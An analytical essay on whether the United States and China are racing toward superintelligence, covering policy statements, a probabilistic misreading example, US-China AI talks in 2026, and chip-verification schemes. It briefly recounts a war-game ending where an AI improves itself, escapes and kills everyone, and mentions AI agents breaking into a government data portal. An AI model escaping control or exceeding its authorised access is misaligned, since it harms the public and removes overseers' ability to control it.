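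Trump's language has since become more dramatic. In September 2026, he said that whoever wins AI wins, and that America was leading China "and all others" and would continue to do so. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but also said that "we have to watch it". His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so when he says America leads the world in superintelligence, he is probably talking about today's chatbots and coding agents, although a Chinese official might not take it that way.

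The evidence that the United States is racing for dominance is mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and that neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that week that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump suggested on Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. He would probably not have suggested this if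 his government were determined to open an unbeatable lead.

### Chinese policy

China's published policy is mainly about using AI. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued an "AI Plus" plan that aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. This fits Kahl's and Rhodium Group's accounts of China concentrating on deployment.

Xi Jinping talks about control more than Trump does. During a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued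 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These statements are brief and general, and a government could make them while developing AI as fast as it could, just as several American companies warn about losing control of AI while making it more powerful.

Beijing hasn't welcomed calls to slow down either, as its reaction to Amodei's plan showed. But the plan was also meant to widen the American lead, so China had reason to reject it whether or not it was racing. We can't tell from its reaction how it would respond to a slowdown that treated both countries equally.

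China's purchases of American chips are also hard to interpret. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence. A country in a desperate hurry would presumably buy as many as it could. But Bessent attributes the small orders to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which would make sense for a government that expected a long contest and didn't want to depend on its rival.

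### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* that the idea of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and suggest why the idea spread. Some of its promoters probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit. Groups with inside information and something to gain also exaggerated foreign threats in earlier rivalries.

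In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best and, by its own account, cost much less. TIME reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist then told the White House that America's lead was narrowing and urged it to cut regulation. He had a commercial reason to say so, but his claim about the lead had some merit. The companies' motives don't prove that the threat is imaginary, but they are a reason to look for better evidence about China.

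The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal since at least 2024. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and called AGI a step toward superintelligence. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Five American companies, however, were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

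These plans show that powerful people in China want to build superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government wants it in order to dominate other countries. American companies also wanted to build superintelligence in 2025, when most of the Trump administration thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely.

Judging by public evidence, China seems to be competing hard to stay near the frontier and to use AI widely, without staking everything on reaching superintelligence first. That could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that the United States was about to get there. They could also be hiding a more ambitious programme that statements and company budgets wouldn't reveal.

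### How a misreading could start the race

Suppose both governments would rather hold back, and each would race only if it thought the other was probably racing. America initially thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing. It then sees China open an enormous data centre. There is a 90% chance that China would do this if it were racing, and a 60% chance if it only wanted better hospitals and factories. America's estimate should rise to 39%.

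Next, a Chinese company announces that it wants to build superintelligence, and China's army says it wants to use AI to make faster decisions. If each sign is as ambiguous as the data centre, the estimate rises to 49% and then to 59%, and America starts to race. America didn't reason badly, even though China wasn't racing. But China can now see that America really is racing, and if it races in response, American officials will think they were right all along. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race in this way if the story of an AI race takes hold.

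The signs in the example are plausible. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Chinese officials must also interpret ambiguous signs, such as the new chip restrictions, which Washington announced three days before Trump met Xi.

To correct its mistake, America would need evidence that China would be unlikely to provide if it were racing. Suppose a restrained China would have a 60% chance of letting inspectors into its data centres, and a racing China only 10%. If China let them in, America's estimate of the probability that China is racing would fall from 59% to 19%. A speech about human control would lower the estimate much less, because a racing government could easily give the same speech.

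Players in the simulation game Intelligence Rising often end up in a race like this. TIME watched a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Each turn, teams representing rival powers divided limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. A moderator told them which technologies their research had brought within reach and how their decisions had changed the odds of various events.

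About an hour into the game, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, which made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. By the time human-level AI was within reach, no player had spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator suggested that they work together, but they distrusted one another and kept racing. In 2027 one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone.

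That ending is very weak evidence about the real world. The game's designers expect powerful AI within a few years and think it is very likely to be dangerous, and they built both assumptions into the rules. They admit that the game is a flawed way to predict the future. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the session, hopes players leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things can go wrong.

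The players' behaviour is slightly better evidence, because they could have chosen to cooperate. But they had hours to decide instead of years, no voters or ministries to answer to, and nothing to lose. People who play China's leaders may also take their idea of China from the American debate, in which case the game will reproduce the belief that Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes, whether or not it is accurate.

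Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 in which officials similarly played out how America and China might act in a race to AGI. The details are classified, so outsiders can't compare the officials' choices with those of the players in Paris.

### The talks since September 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. China calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House prefers "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"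 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The incident channel could help keep either country from mistaking a break-in by the other's AI agents for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government data portal, and American AI agents might one day get into a Chinese power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington could then assure Beijing that the break-in wasn't deliberate. A hotline would help only if the American official who answered it knew what had happened. The official might not, since companies can be slow to disclose incidents, as OpenAI was in announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack. The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident and who should take the call.

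Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends would still count as involved, and Liao worries that commanders will come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

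The governments set 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN. Bessent had said earlier in the month that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. This could make both countries' AI safer, but nothing they have announced would limit how fast either develops it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because Trump is confident that America is ahead. If so, China catching up might make Trump less willing.

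American politics could also disrupt the talks. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he has promised. But some Democrats want to go much further than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

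### What an agreement would have to verify

Before trusting an agreement to slow down, each country would want to know how many AI chips the other had, where they were and what they were being used for. Outsiders can already find very large data centres and estimate their capacity, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. It is much harder for them to tell whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

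The secure processor that Aarne and Petrie propose to build into AI chips would help with this, because it could produce reports of a chip's activity that other countries could check. But each country would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs are unlikely to be secure enough, partly because chip companies rush to release new products. Countries might also fear that a rival's spies had hidden a weakness in the design.

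They could deal with this by designing the processor together and justifying every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock itself whenever the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the extra cost of each chip from 5% to 10%.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. They could lock the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, send the processors to randomly chosen test sites and closely examine about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a country tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them, though they would still have to recognise the tampering.

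This kind of sampling is good at detecting large violations but bad at detecting small ones, and violations can become smaller as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. If training a forbidden model took 10,000 tampered chips today and that number halved every year, it would take about 310 in five years.

| Years from now | Tampered chips needed | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
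|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,250 | 71% |
| 5 | About 310 | 27% |
| 8 | About 40 | 4% |

Inspectors could examine more devices each year, but Rendall and colleagues expect people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Sampling would also do little to stop thieves from stealing a finished model, since they might need to compromise only one device.

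At first, the bigger problem would be the chips countries already have, which lack the new processor. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to register these chips, along with data centres and chip factories, so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. National intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites and probably report what they found, as they do with nuclear weapons. Some small clusters would escape notice, but Aarne and Petrie think this is tolerable as long as the most powerful models need many more chips than those clusters contain.

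They believe countries could build a basic version of this system fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. A government that waited until superintelligence looked close might therefore want an agreement it had no way to check. America and China could avoid this by developing the inspection technology now, even if neither is ready to promise a slowdown.

Joint research on AI safety would need much less inspection than restrictions on AI, because neither country would have to trust the other's count of its chips. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail, and it would make the first country to build superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. But the two countries might hesitate to share their best methods, because an AI that reliably does what its developers want is also more useful to an army.
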